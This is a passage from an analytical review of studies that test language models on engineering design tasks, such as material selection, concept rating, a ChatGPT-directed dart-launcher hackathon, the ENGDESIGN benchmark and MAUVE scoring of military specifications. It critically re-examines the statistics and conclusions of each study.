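The researchers identified two failure modes: this generosity, and scores that depended too little on the scenario. Part of their evidence for the second is unsound. They compare the standard deviation of the experts' scores, 3.35 overall, with GPT-4's 2.49, but the experts' figure includes disagreement between people, while each model gave a single answer per question. A fairer comparison would use the experts' average for each question. The scores for single materials are more convincing. Mixtral gave titanium a 9 in almost every scenario, and GPT-4 usually gave thermosets, which are plastics that set permanently, a 7. A designer who asked GPT-4 about thermosets for a helmet and then for a spacecraft would get nearly the same answer.

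GPT-4's six largest errors show why a gap between its scores and the experts' needs to be judged case by case. Because scores run from 0 to 10, the size of each error also limits the possible values of the experts' average.

| Scenario | Material | GPT-4's score relative to the experts' average | Experts' average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light kitchen utensil grip | Elastomer (rubbery material) | +6.21 | 3.8 or less |
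| Light underwater component | Wood | +5.47 | 4.5 or less |
| Corrosion-resistant underwater component | Thermoplastic | +5.37 | 4.6 or less |
| Heat-resistant kitchen utensil grip | Aluminium | −4.21 | 4.2 or more |
| Strong kitchen utensil grip | Glass | −4.47 | 4.5 or more |
| Light sports helmet | Steel | −4.58 | 4.6 or more |

Several of the model's answers look at least as sensible as the experts'. Many kitchen tools have rubbery grips, plastics do not rust, and steel is an odd choice for a light helmet. The right score for aluminium depends on whether "heat resistant" means the grip must survive heat or keep it away from the hand. Aluminium can survive heat but conducts it too well to protect the hand. Treating the survey average as the right answer counts all six answers as failures of the model.

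### What changing the prompt did

Grandi and colleagues also tried asking for all nine scores in one answer, which they call parallel prompting. This cut the number of prompts from 144 to 16 and GPT-4's running time from 3 minutes to 35 seconds, although the researchers had to correct the format of many answers by hand. Mixtral's error fell from 3.24 to 2.86 and its z-score from 0.72 to 0.27. GPT-4's error fell only slightly, from 2.95 to 2.91. MechGPT's error rose from 3.02 to 3.37 because it gave many materials a 0. The average error across the three models changed little, from 3.07 to 3.05.

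Parallel prompting may have helped Mixtral because it presented the alternatives together. It was also closer to the survey respondents' task, since they had scored all nine materials within one question. Asking GPT-4 to describe how a material would perform before scoring it raised the model's error to 3.48 and its z-score to 0.82. A designer who asks a model whether titanium would work may therefore get a more favorable answer than one who asks it to compare titanium with eight other materials, at least with models of that generation.

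*Eval Role Model Size in Agentic AI* (2026), a follow-up published by Autodesk Research, compared models answering alone with agents that could search for information. Larger models did not consistently match the human survey scores more closely, and some models had trouble following the instructions. Newer models differ from GPT-4 in more than size, so these results do not show how the strongest models of 2026 would score.

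A better measure would accept more than one good answer. *LMBuild* (2026), a test of models that design buildable structures, sorts 23 materials into nine classes and compiles the acceptable classes for each part from several independent sources. A model loses marks only for choosing a material outside the acceptable classes. This is fairer than using a survey average when experts are divided between two answers, though a list based on existing products could also exclude a good new idea.

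### Rating whole concepts

Models also show both failure modes when they rate complete products. Xuan, Ai and Lee (2026), in *An Interactive Multi-Agent System for Evaluation of New Product Concepts*, built a committee from eight copies of GPT-4.1. Each had a role, such as patent expert, research engineer or market analyst, and could look up evidence online before giving a score. The committee discussed three concepts for professional computer monitors until it agreed on scores out of 10 for six criteria.

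At first the committee gave the three concepts nearly identical totals of 44.5, 45.5 and 45.0 out of 60. It scored all three 9 for market opportunity and 7 for the resources they would need. A marketing director at a display manufacturer, who had not seen the committee's results, gave the same concepts 7, 6.5 and 8 for market opportunity. The committee's scores were too high and too similar, much as GPT-4's had been for materials.

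Xuan and colleagues then fine-tuned the model, training it further on review scores for 382 monitors. After that, the committee ranked the concepts in the same order as the experts, and all 18 of its scores were within half a point of theirs. The average gap fell from about 0.9 points to 0.3.

These results need a larger test, because two rankings of three concepts match by chance one time in six. Only two experts took part. The marketing director scored the three criteria about the market and a product development manager scored the three about technology, so the study does not measure how well experts agree. A second marketing director might have ranked the monitors differently. It is also unclear how reviews of finished monitors could teach a model to judge whether a new one deserves a patent. The printed total for one concept is a point too high (38.5 instead of 37.5), but this does not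 change the ranking.

### Predicting cost and performance

Once a design has been built, researchers can compare the model's and the experts' estimates with its real cost and performance. Yong and Camburn (2026), in *Predictive Prototyping*, did this for 12 designs, including an emergency ventilator, a brass boat propeller, a model rocket and a plastic-pipe quadcopter. Thirty designers and engineers, with an average of 5.2 years in industry, saw a picture and a description of each design and estimated what it cost to build and how it performed on one measure, such as thrust or flight time. GPT-4o answered the same questions 30 times, both on its own and with access to a database of more than 20,000 projects from the do-it-yourself site Instructables.

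| Source of the estimate | Cost error | Performance error | Costs within 50% | Performance figures within 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts, individually | 194% | 385% | 0 of 12 | 0 of 12 |
| Experts, as a group | 85% | 211% | 4 of 12 | 4 of 12 |
| GPT-4o, single answers | 58% | 109% | 8 of 12 | 4 of 12 |
| GPT-4o, 30 answers together | 45% | 86% | 8 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| GPT-4o with database, single answers | 20% | 33% | 12 of 12 | 10 of 12 |
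| GPT-4o with database, 30 answers together | 12% | 22% | 12 of 12 | 11 of 12 |

GPT-4o beat the experts on questions about cost and performance, even without the database. A designer who followed the model on these questions rather than a colleague would usually have been closer to the truth.

The size of the advantage is less certain. Few engineers know ventilators, propellers and rockets equally well, so a specialist in any one of them might have done much better. Some participants also mistook the model rocket for a real space rocket. The error for individual answers is a root mean square, which squares each error before averaging, so a few wild guesses can make up most of it.

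The database results may be partly due to GPT-4o looking up the answers. Yong and Camburn took the 12 designs from online repositories and research papers, and they thank the designs' owners, including Instructables contributors. They do not report removing the test designs from the database. Some of the designs may also have been in GPT-4o's training data, which would help it even without the database.

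Yong and Camburn suggest that asking the model repeatedly and averaging its answers improves accuracy. Their table cannot show by how much, because it reports root mean square error for single answers and mean absolute error for groups. The same two errors of 10% and 90% give a root mean square error of 64% but a mean absolute error of 50%.

People did better than GPT-4o with the database at predicting usability problems. Their answers scored 81 for similarity to the issues in the original project documents, and GPT-4o's scored 72. But the measure compares keywords such as "portable" and "modular", so the score is weak evidence of whether anyone had spotted a real problem.

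With support from Dyson, which makes the hairdryer, the researchers also built one of the model's suggestions, a hairdryer nozzle with internal vanes. The model had predicted 10% to 15% more airflow and a 6% to 12% improvement in noise. In tests, airflow rose by an average of 10%, while noise improved by only 3%. A single nozzle cannot show how reliable such forecasts are, but comparing numerical predictions made in advance with measurements is a useful way to test them.

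### Predicting what users prefer

On questions of taste, models' choices should be compared with those of users rather than experts. *Distorted Perspectives of LLM-Simulated Preferences* (Kuric, Demcak and Krajcovic, 2026) used 29 preference tests that various organisations had run with a total of 2,073 people. The tests contained 78 tasks, each a choice between alternative designs. The researchers gave models the same images and questions, plus a description of the audience, and asked them to simulate a set of responses. They then checked whether the most popular design in the simulated responses matched people's actual favourite.

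The simulated audience and the real one had the same first choice in 53% of the tasks with GPT-4.1 and 65% with GPT-5.2. How good these rates are depends on the number of options, since a guess is right half the time with two designs and a third of the time with three. It also depends on how strongly the real users favoured one design. If they split 36 to 35, a second group could easily have reversed the result. Kuric and colleagues could have split each group of participants in half and counted how often the halves had the same favourite. Without such a baseline, 65% could be close to the best possible score or far below it.

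Kuric and colleagues conclude that GPT-5.2 brought no significant improvement, but the test they report for this (p = 0.63) concerns a different measure, the share of tasks in which the simulated and real votes had detectably different distributions (44% for GPT-4.1 and 38% for GPT-5.2). If the models were equally good, a gap at least this large would often appear by chance. The test doesn't show that they are equally good, because a small study can easily miss a real difference.

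GPT-5.2 was ahead by 12 percentage points on the first-choice measure. If the two models' results came from separate sets of 78 tasks, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 3 points worse to 27 points better. The data are therefore compatible with no improvement or a large one. A comparison of that size would reliably detect only a gap of about 22 points or more.

Both models did the same tasks, so a more sensitive test would be a paired one, which uses only the tasks where one model matched the experts' choice and the other didn't. The percentages imply about 41 matches for GPT-4.1 and 51 for GPT-5.2, a net gain of 10. If GPT-5.2 matched the experts on 14 tasks that GPT-4.1 missed, and missed 4 that GPT-4.1 matched, the p-value would be about 0.03. If those counts were 20 and 10, it would be about 0.10. The overall percentages don't show how many tasks changed in each direction,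 so the study doesn't establish whether the newer model is better.

The simulation method made a clearer difference than the choice of model. When GPT-4.1 simulated the whole audience together, it spread the votes too evenly. Its average result was equivalent to a two-option split of about 65 to 35, compared with about 72 to 28 for real people. When it simulated participants one at a time, nearly all of them chose the same design, equivalent to a split of 95 to 5. A designer could take the first result as a sign that either option would do, and the second as near-unanimous support.

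The reasons the models gave for their choices were also unreliable. Some were based on the good visibility of a button that was identical in every option. Some real participants said they disliked all the designs, but no simulated response included this complaint.

The designs were digital, mostly website and app interfaces, so the results may not carry over to physical products. All three researchers are affiliated with UXtweak, which sells the online research platform that supplied the tests. The firm benefits if companies believe models cannot replace real participants, although the researchers declare no competing interests.

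### One robot, two sets of assumptions

Engineering calculations rest on assumptions too, though they might seem to be a firmer standard than opinions. In *Large Language Models for Model-Based Robot Design*, Wilhelm, Zhou and Napp (2026) studied a small robot that follows a line on the floor. The task was to choose one part of each of seven types, including a motor, a battery and wheels, from a catalogue with more than 20 trillion possible combinations. A good robot is cheap, fast and able to carry a heavy load.

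The researchers compared two formulations of this problem, each a list of equations and limits that determines which combinations would work and how well. GPT-5.5 drafted one, and a human designer revised it over several rounds, partly using observations of real robots. An expert wrote the other without seeing the first. An optimisation program then found the best designs under each formulation, keeping a design only if no other workable design was at least as good on cost, speed and load and better on at least one of them. The expert's formulation produced 69 such designs and the model-assisted one 34.

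The researchers then checked each set of designs against the limits in the other formulation. Of the expert's 69 designs, 29 met all the limits of the model-assisted formulation, 34 broke at least one, and 6 lacked the data for a full check. The model-assisted designs dominated 22 of the 29. Of the 34 model-assisted designs, 7 met all the expert's limits, and the expert's designs dominated one of those 7.

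Each set of designs had an advantage when judged by the formulation that produced it, so the first result is not a win for the model and the second is not a win for the expert. The optimiser had already found the best designs in the catalogue under the model-assisted formulation, so the expert's designs could at most tie with them under that formulation, and 7 did. An optimiser also tends to choose designs that only just satisfy the limits, since spare capacity costs money, so a small change to a limit can rule out many of them.

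The largest source of disagreement was how long the battery would last. The expert counted all the energy on the battery's label, while the model-assisted formulation counted only part of it as usable and also subtracted losses. For a robot that draws 8 watts, has a battery labelled 10 watt-hours and must run for one hour, the expert's method gives 10 / 8 = 1.25 hours, so the design passes. If only 80% of the energy is usable and 15% of that is lost, the running time is 10 × 0.8 × 0.85 / 8 = 0.85 hours, and the same design fails.

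This explains why many of the expert's designs failed the model-assisted check, but not why so many model-assisted designs failed the expert's check. A robot that lasts an hour on part of its battery should also last an hour on all of it, so those designs must have failed for other reasons. The two formulations also calculated power differently and had different rules about which motors could run from which supply.

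The more cautious battery assumption is probably more realistic, since real batteries and circuits waste energy. But too much caution excludes cheaper or lighter robots that would have worked. Wilhelm and colleagues don't treat either formulation as the truth. The result also isn't a direct comparison between a model and an expert, because a person had corrected the model's draft. Of the 43 best designs under an early version, 19 broke the limits of the final one.

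GPT-5.5 did worse when it chose the parts itself, without the formulation or the optimiser. In 30 attempts, half for the line-following robot and half for a quadcopter, it produced no design that the researchers could confirm as workable. Twenty-three designs broke at least one limit, and the other seven used parts with missing data. The researchers checked the designs against the model-assisted formulations, and the one for the line-following robot also rejected about half of the expert's designs. Even so, 29 of the expert's 69 designs passed, compared with none of GPT-5.5's 15 for that robot. The expert used an optimiser, so the gap reflects GPT-5.5's lack of one as much as its engineering knowledge.

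If a model writes down its assumptions, a reviewer can at least check them. A designer who sees "80% of the battery's energy is usable" can look up the battery's data sheet or run the robot until it stops. If the model only recommends a battery, she has to work out the assumptions herself.

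## What happens when a model directs the design work

A designer who asks a model about one material can easily discard a bad answer. In a whole project, later answers depend on earlier ones, because the concept determines which parts the team looks for, and those parts determine what it can test. Researchers have put a model in charge of such a project once, in a student contest, and have since asked many models for complete designs that a simulation can check.

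### The dart-launcher contest

*ChatGPT as an inventor* (2025) describes a 48-hour hackathon that Ege, Øvrebø and colleagues ran at the Norwegian University of Science and Technology in October 2023. Six teams of two had to build a free-standing device that fires a foam dart as far as possible. Each team had about $30, any parts it could scavenge from the university workshop, and access to machines such as 3D printers and laser cutters. At the end, each team got one shot with a new dart.

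Ten fifth-year mechanical engineering students made up five of the six teams. The sixth team consisted of two recent graduates who carried out ChatGPT's instructions. They told it to make all the decisions, offered to act as its "arms and feet", and asked it to ignore any suggestions they made. They used GPT-4 for most of the 97 exchanges and GPT-3.5 for a few after they hit the usage limit at the end of the first day. The students didn't know that a model was directing one of the teams.

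| Team | Final design | Distance | Recorded prototypes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team 3 | Air from a plastic bottle and a foot pump | 37.66 m | 16 |
| Team 6 (ChatGPT) | Spring in an aluminium tube | 14.80 m | 15 |
| Team 2 | Spring in an aluminium tube | 8.07 m | 13 |
| Team 1 | Compressed air from an old fire extinguisher | 6.56 m | 9 |
| Team 4 | Elastic bands launching a paper plane with the dart inside | 5.06 m | 14 |
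| Team 5 | Slingshot made of balloons | 0.06 m | 22 |

ChatGPT's launcher beat four of the five student teams, but the winning team's dart flew two and a half times as far as ChatGPT's. The median distance among the student teams was 6.56 metres.

The prototype counts are unreliable. Ege and colleagues report 116 prototypes in their text, but the counts in their table add up to 89, and their 2024 preprint has the same mismatch. Teams also earned points for every prototype they recorded, so a high count may partly reflect diligent record-keeping. The researchers conclude that ChatGPT's team worked much like the winning team because both built about 15 prototypes, split about evenly between new ideas and refinements. That similarity is weak evidence, since teams can build the same number of prototypes and still make very different decisions about them.

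### Where ChatGPT's decisions went wrong

Much of the project went well. ChatGPT asked what materials were available and proposed five concepts, all of which could plausibly propel a dart. When a spring bent sideways under compression, it correctly diagnosed buckling and recommended keeping the spring straight with a slightly wider tube. Over several rounds of testing, its changes raised the spring launcher's range from 5 to 12 metres.

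ChatGPT first chose compressed air, the principle that later won the contest. The participants then reported that the bicycle pump was broken and they had no coupling to join a 6 mm tube to a 1¼-inch valve. ChatGPT replied that "we might want to pivot to another mechanism" and switched to a spring. It did not suggest making an adapter, although it recommended the workshop's 3D printers at other times. Ege and colleagues judge that ChatGPT gave up a promising concept too early. But nobody knows how far ChatGPT's version would have fired. The students' two air launchers reached 37.66 and 6.56 metres, and cold weather hampered the weaker one.

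Later, ChatGPT made the opposite mistake and stuck with the spring launcher after refinements stopped adding distance. It acknowledged diminishing returns but recommended more testing, more practice and, against the rules, a more aerodynamic dart. It proposed a launcher powered by elastic bands only after the organisers had the participants ask for one of the original ideas. The new launcher reached 10 metres but shot crookedly, and with little time left the team went back to the spring.

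A designer deciding whether to persist with a concept would estimate how much more distance each option could give in the remaining time. The ChatGPT replies that Ege and colleagues quote contain no such estimate. In both cases ChatGPT seems to have continued from whatever the latest message described, proposing a new concept after an obstacle and further refinements once a launcher worked. The participants also kept everything in one conversation, which may have encouraged the kind of repetition that Deng and colleagues describe. A fresh conversation might have produced a new concept sooner, but they did not try one.

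ChatGPT also made the launcher more complicated than it had to be. Pulling out a pin releases the spring. To pull the pin, ChatGPT first specified an electromagnetic actuator, which proved too weak, and then a geared motor that winds in a fishing line. At one point it suggested a second motor to compress the spring. A person could have done both jobs by hand. The participants told the organisers that they were embarrassed by what they were building, particularly because they could not tell the other teams whose idea it was. But people add needless complexity too. Team 2 used the same kind of motorised trigger, possibly after seeing ChatGPT's in the shared workshop.

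Many of ChatGPT's building instructions were too vague to follow. One was only to design a mechanism that compresses and releases a spring. ChatGPT first described a moving block that would hit the dart, and later an airtight piston that would push air behind the dart, which is a different principle. Another instruction was to run ropes through pulleys that ChatGPT had not mentioned before. The team needed 18 exchanges to reach its first testable prototype. ChatGPT also kept suggesting tactics for larger teams, and told the participants to brainstorm although they had ruled that out in their first message.

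Finally, ChatGPT never asked which machines the workshop had, although the first message invited questions. The organisers had left this information out on purpose. In trial runs, listing the machines often led ChatGPT to propose making every prototype on the last one listed, whether that was a 3D printer or a laser cutter. Listing the available machines may therefore skew the answer, but ChatGPT can't take them into account if the designer leaves them out.

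One of the researchers sorted the exchanges into six categories that ChatGPT had proposed. Instructions received 33 labels, troubleshooting 22 and clarification 20. ChatGPT produced nearly all the instructions, while the participants mostly reported problems and asked what ChatGPT meant. These figures are also rough, because the overall total is 108 labels but the separate totals for ChatGPT and the participants, 78 and 53, add up to 131. Even so, about one exchange in five involved clarification, an effort that the final distances do not measure.

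### What one team can show

The contest showed that in 2023 GPT-4 could direct two trained people in producing a working launcher. The result isn't enough to prove that GPT-4 designs better than most engineering students, because a team no better or worse than the others would have come first or second one time in three by chance.

Each distance also comes from a single shot, and the cold impaired the rubbery parts of two rival launchers. The two graduates had a year more education than the students, and their skill affected everything they built. Their training probably also shaped their questions, since a novice might not think to ask how tightly two parts should fit. Isolating ChatGPT's contribution would have required several similar pairs, some directed by ChatGPT and some designing for themselves.

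The main limitation for studying over-reliance is that the rules required participants to obey the model, even when they thought its ideas were bad. The contest therefore cannot show how readily designers defer to a model. It does show that some departures from good practice are easy to see, since the participants recognised the motorised trigger as unnecessary. The disadvantage of abandoning compressed air was much harder to see and became apparent only when another team won with it. Ege and colleagues believe that a little critical thinking by the participants would have greatly improved the result. They offer six recommendations on that basis but did not test them.

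### Designs that a simulation can check

A benchmark, meaning a fixed set of tasks with automatic scoring, can test far more designs than a contest. *Toward Engineering AGI* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduced ENGDESIGN, a benchmark of 101 tasks from nine fields of engineering. In a typical task, the model receives numerical requirements for a controller, such as how quickly a system must settle and how far it may overshoot. The model returns the controller's parameters, and a program simulates or calculates the result. The program gives a score out of 100, with partial credit, and records a pass only if the design meets every requirement. Each task has a reference design that passes, which shows that the task can be solved.

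These tasks start at a later stage than most conceptual design, because somebody has already written the requirements and often chosen the working principle. Only 20 of the 101 tasks concern mechanical systems or structures, and most of the others involve control, signal processing or electronics.

OpenAI's o3 had the highest pass rate, 34.4%, compared with 15.7% for GPT-4o. The highest pass rate on the seven mechanical tasks was 28.6%, and no model passed any of the five analog circuit tasks. o3's average score was 49, well above its pass rate, so many of its failed designs met some of their requirements.

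Every model tried each task three times, which allowed Guo and colleagues to measure what they call robustness:

R = tasks passed in all three trials / tasks passed in at least one trial.

Consider two imaginary models that each try ten tasks three times:

| | Tasks passed three times | Tasks passed once | Tasks never passed | Pass rate | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 4 | 0 | 6 | 12/30 = 40% | 4/4 = 1 |
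| Model B | 2 | 6 | 2 | 12/30 = 40% | 2/8 = 0.25 |

Model B can solve twice as many tasks as model A, but a designer who asks only once will usually get a failed design on six of the eight it can solve. In the real test, R was 0.61 for o3 and 0.20 for Gemini 2.0 Flash, so o3 failed at least once on about four in ten of the tasks it could solve. The measure ignores tasks the model never solves, so a model that passed one easy task three times and failed the other 100 would score a perfect 1.

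Guo and colleagues also labelled the errors in failed designs from three models by hand. A design could have several kinds of error, and since the percentages add up to 100, they appear to be shares of all labels, not of all failed designs. Two of the models had the following errors:

| Type of error | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| Lack of engineering knowledge | 31.9% | 30.7% |
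| Violation of a stated constraint | 31.9% | 36.0% |
| Textbook solution that does not fit the task | 15.9% | 10.5% |
| Invented equations, parameters or designs | 12.4% | 13.2% |
| Miscalculation | 6.2% | 7.0% |
| Other | 1.7% | 2.6% |

The 45-degree launch angle for a foam dart would count as a textbook solution that does not fit the problem. Miscalculations made up at most 9% of the labels for any of the three models, so a reviewer who only rechecks the arithmetic will miss most errors. Comparing the design with the stated constraints should reveal more errors.

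The benchmark also includes a small example of needless complexity. Guo and colleagues asked GPT-4o to remove noise from images, with and without an instruction to reason step by step. With the instruction, GPT-4o added an unnecessary filter, and its score fell from 73 to 69. Across the freely available tasks, though, the instruction raised the pass rate slightly, from 12.7% to 14.3%.

In a further experiment, four models could revise their designs on 71 of the tasks. After each attempt, the model received its previous design with the score, the measured performance and any error messages. o3's pass rate started slightly below the 34% it achieved on the full benchmark and rose to almost 60% after ten rounds. The models still failed every analog circuit task.

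Some of that gain may come from having more attempts. A model with an independent 10% chance of passing on each try would pass at least once in ten tries 65% of the time, even if it learned nothing from the feedback. The experiment had no comparison group that received ten attempts without feedback. The feedback was also unusually good, because it came from the same program that decided whether the design passed. A dart-launcher team gets comparable feedback on distance by firing the launcher, but it may have no such test for safety or ease of use.

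### Recognising an absurd design

A designer may also ask a model to check her own idea, which requires the model to object when the idea is bad. Heesch, Eilermann and colleagues (2025) included tests of this in *Evaluating Large Language Models for Real-World Engineering Tasks*, which put more than 100 engineering questions to GPT-4o and three models that a company could run on its own computers. They asked each question several times and counted only the worst answer. A wrong answer scored 0, an answer worthy of a junior engineer 0.5, and one worthy of a senior engineer 1.

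Twenty of the questions concerned the purpose behind a design. Some included an absurdity, such as a grossly overpowered motor, to test whether the model would reject it. The four models averaged 0.38 in this category, their lowest average in the study. GPT-4o also scored 0.38, compared with 0.88 for explaining why a design has its particular structure. The models often accepted proposals that would work technically but made no sense for the design's purpose. Heesch and colleagues also found that models tended to elaborate on proposals they should have rejected.

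The ranking of the categories is uncertain. Judging by the scores, each category in this part appears to have had only four questions, so improving a single answer by one grade would raise a model's score by 0.125. DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.63 on the absurd designs, matching its best result in this part. Counting only the worst answer is sensible for a safety check, but it understates the quality of the answers a designer would typically see. If a model answers a question correctly 80% of the time, three independent answers will all be correct only 51% of the time.

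### How quickly does this evidence expire?

The hackathon article, published more than a year after the contest, warns that later models may not share the weaknesses it found. The amount of change since these early tests varies by test. *Physical-Engineering's Last Exam* (*PLE*, 2026) compares older and newer models on the same 85 tasks. Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged about 14%, while its successor, Gemini 4 Argon, scored between 31% and 43%, depending on the software that connected it to its tools. Claude Opus 5.5 reached 51%, but it also graded part of the answers, which may have favoured it. An evaluation of Gemini 3.1 Pro would therefore be a poor guide to how either newer model performs.

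On ENGDESIGN, by contrast, scores barely changed between 2025 and early 2026. In *Grounding LLMs in Scientific Discovery via Embodied Actions*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave 92 of the tasks to newer models. Without tools, Gemini 3 Pro averaged 53 out of 100, GPT-5.2 averaged 52 and Claude Opus 4.5 averaged 49. The best average in the original study was 50, on a slightly larger set of tasks. These scores include partial credit, so they are not comparable with the 34% pass rate.

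Feedback raised scores more than the newer models did. Zhang and colleagues built a system that monitors a simulation while it runs, so that the model can stop the simulation and correct the design. This raised GPT-5.2's average to 65. On the 45 tasks that use the engineering software MATLAB, GPT-5.2 averaged 71 with the full system and 57 without the live monitoring. A designer who uses a chat window without a simulator may therefore have gained less from the newer models than published scores suggest.

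The strongest models of late 2026 have become much better at respecting stated constraints, at least when a program reports violations. *PhysDesignBench* (Momeni, Rahmani et al., 2026) tested 11 combinations of models and supporting software on 26 tasks, mostly involving chips that guide light. In 16 tasks the model had to find its own design, and in the other ten it had to reconstruct a published device. GPT-6 Astra submitted a valid design for all 16 open-ended tasks, meaning one that met the limits on geometry, manufacture and operation. It violated limits many times along the way but corrected the violations before submitting. The weakest combination submitted only two valid designs.

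Valid designs still often performed poorly. Only two of GPT-6 Astra's 16 valid designs came within 5% of every performance target. Across all 26 tasks, it passed five (19%), as did Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol. The tasks are different from those on which o3 scored 34%, and probably harder, so the lower pass rate does not mean that models have become worse. Momeni and colleagues report no human results, so nobody knows how many targets an experienced engineer would meet in the same time.

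It is less clear whether models have become more consistent. Momeni and colleagues ran Claude Sonnet 5.5 three times on every task. The overall score barely changed, but results on some tasks varied considerably. Zhang and colleagues found that when models answered without tools, the best and worst of three scores differed by more than 20 points on about a quarter of the ENGDESIGN tasks. Neither study reports the robustness ratio that Guo and colleagues used, so their results do not show a trend, but the variation still gives a designer with a single task reason to ask the model more than once.

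Only indirect evidence exists on whether newer models still persist too long or give up too early. A model-based review of the work logs from *PhysDesignBench* found unproductive repetition in 3 of 13 runs by the small model GLM 5.3 Flash. In another run, the same model calculated the correction for a sign error but then continued with the uncorrected version. *EngiWorld* (2026), which tests models in professional engineering software, found that failed runs took 1.7 to 4 times as many steps as successful ones in nearly every type of task. The models may have persisted with a bad approach, or the tasks they failed may have needed more steps.

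*EngiWorld* also suggests that manufacturing is still a weak point. Claude Opus 5 scored 45 on computer-aided design, but no model scored above 12.5 on the 16 tasks in computer-aided manufacturing, which involves preparing a part to be made by machine. These tasks do not test whether a model would ask what machines a workshop has.

Scores on a public benchmark can also become less informative when developers tune their systems on it. *RRSI* (2026) describes a method that improves the software around a model by trial and error, using 61 ENGDESIGN tasks without setting any aside for testing. A system tuned this way could score well on ENGDESIGN without being equally good at new tasks. For that reason, *RRSI* also tests its systems on a separate benchmark, with the ENGDESIGN tasks removed.

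Several weaknesses from the hackathon do not appear to have been retested. In the simulation benchmarks, a program reads the design, so vague building instructions don't lower the model's score unless they make the design itself invalid. The tasks also specify the available tools and the requirements, so the model has little need to ask about them. No one seems to have repeated the absurd-design questions with a 2026 model, although Heesch and colleagues have published them. Until someone runs these tests, the results from GPT-4 and GPT-4o indicate what to check in a newer model, but not how often it will fail.

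## Documents that read like an expert's but contain errors

The second premise of the argument is that fluent text makes departures from expert practice hard to see. A controller that misses its targets fails in simulation, however well the model explains it. No program can check a page of requirements in the same way, so a reader has to judge it, and good writing may influence that judgement. In the most directly relevant study, models wrote parts of the planning documents for a military vehicle.

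### Why fluency is weak evidence of reliability

Fluency is how well a text reads and how closely it follows the conventions of its genre, including grammar, format and vocabulary. Reliability is how often its statements are correct and suit their purpose. A reader can judge fluency from the text alone, but needs outside knowledge or a test to judge reliability.

With human authors, fluency is some evidence of reliability. An engineer who writes a cost estimate in the right terms and for the right fiscal year has probably worked with many such estimates and knows roughly what vehicles cost. Suppose half of the specifications engineers write are sound, and that 90% of the sound ones and 30% of the unsound ones read well. Then 75% of those that read well are sound.

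Language models write almost everything well, so good prose is little evidence that a document is sound. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that half of a model's specifications are sound, and that 99% of the sound ones and 97% of the unsound ones read well. Then 50.5% of the specifications that read well are sound, barely more than the 50% of all specifications. Good prose is similarly uninformative whenever sound and unsound texts are about equally fluent. A reader who has learned from colleagues' work to trust a polished document will trust a model's too much.

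### A vehicle that exists only on paper

Topcu, Husain and colleagues (2025), in *Trust at Your Own Peril*, compared models' writing with Bulldog, a teaching case created by staff at the US Defense Acquisition University. The case describes a fictional unmanned ground vehicle that finds and neutralises threats such as landmines. Its documents set out what the users need, how they would use the vehicle and how well it must perform. The researchers split these documents into passages of one or two paragraphs and wrote a prompt for each, producing about 52 pairs of prompts and expert responses.

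Every prompt began with the same background text, which told the model to act as a systems engineer with over 30 years of experience, described the vehicle and three of its missions, and asked for verbose answers in defence terminology. The researchers wrote the request for a particular passage in three versions and gave all three to GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and Claude. The first version named the passage, the second added detail about its content, such as a brief rationale, and the third also limited its length, for example to four sentences.

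### What a MAUVE score measures

Topcu and colleagues compared the models' passages with the experts' using MAUVE, a score from 0 to 1 for how closely two bodies of text resemble each other. A program converts each text from both sources into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text, and uses the embeddings to sort all the texts into clusters of similar ones. It then calculates what share of the experts' texts falls into each cluster (P) and what share of the model's texts does (Q).

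The program next blends the two sets of shares into a mixture, R = λP + (1 − λ)Q, and measures how far each set is from the mixture. It uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which for P is

KL(P‖R) = Σ Pᵢ log(Pᵢ / Rᵢ), summed over the clusters.

It repeats this for many values of λ between 0 and 1, converts each divergence to exp(−c × KL), where c is a constant, and plots the resulting pairs as a curve. The area under the curve is the MAUVE score. Suppose there are two clusters, one of short passages full of figures and one of long descriptive passages. If the first cluster contains 60% of the experts' texts and 60% of the model's, every divergence is 0 and the score is 1. If it contains all of the experts' texts and none of the model's, the score is close to 0.

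The calculation doesn't check whether statements are true. It also doesn't check whether a passage answers its prompt, because the program compares whole sets of passages and ignores which response belongs to which request. A model that returned the experts' own 52 passages in shuffled order, with the cost estimate under "rail transport" and the mine detector under "cost", would score a perfect 1.

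Tests of MAUVE have found other gaps. According to *On the Usefulness of Embeddings, Clusters and Strings for Text Generator Evaluation* (2022), its clusters respond to changes in syntax and coherence but not to several kinds of surface change. *On the Blind Spots of Model-Based Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation* (2022) found that, with some embeddings, MAUVE can fail to detect switched sentences, as well as errors in certain positions in a text. A paragraph would probably stay in the same cluster if one price in it were changed.

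### The jump from 0 to 0.99

The scores for the three versions of the prompts were as follows.

| Version of the prompt | Claude | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passage named | 0.0000 | 0.0000 | 0.0000 |
| Detail on content added | 0.0003 | 0.0001 | 0.0000 |
| Length limit added | 0.9932 | 0.9749 | 0.9137 |

Asking for specific content barely changed the scores, but limiting the length raised them almost to the maximum. Before the limit, the models' answers varied widely in length, and one request for a "brief" response produced five paragraphs. The background text included an instruction to give verbose answers, which probably contributed to the length.

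The models' text came to resemble the experts' mainly because the last change to the prompts made it about as long. That change required no engineering knowledge. Topcu and colleagues based each limit on the length of the expert's passage, which a designer writing a new document would not have. They nonetheless take the jump in similarity as a sign that only an expert, who already knows what a passage should contain, can get expert-like text from a model.

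*RankGen* (2022), a study of text generation, notes that shorter texts get higher MAUVE scores, so it kept lengths roughly equal across the methods it compared. It also used 7,713 texts per run because the official advice is to use at least 5,000. Topcu and colleagues give the minimum as 50 and had 52. *MAUVE Scores for Generative Models* (2022) suggests that the number of clusters should grow with the cube root of the number of texts. The cube root of 52 is less than 4, so this sample may support only a few clusters. A single shared trait, such as length, could then determine which cluster a passage joins.

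The *MAUVE* documentation recommends using the score to compare models and calls the absolute value "less meaningful". A score of 0.99 therefore doesn't mean that the text is 99% expert-like. The ranking of the three models is also weak evidence because it is based on so few texts, and GPT-4, the more capable of the two OpenAI models, came last.

The researchers then read the highest-scoring set, Claude's answers to the prompts with length limits, alongside the experts' passages. They found serious errors in Claude's answers, which they grouped into three failure modes. These errors are much better evidence than the scores that a text can closely resemble an expert's without being correct.

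### Requirements fixed too early

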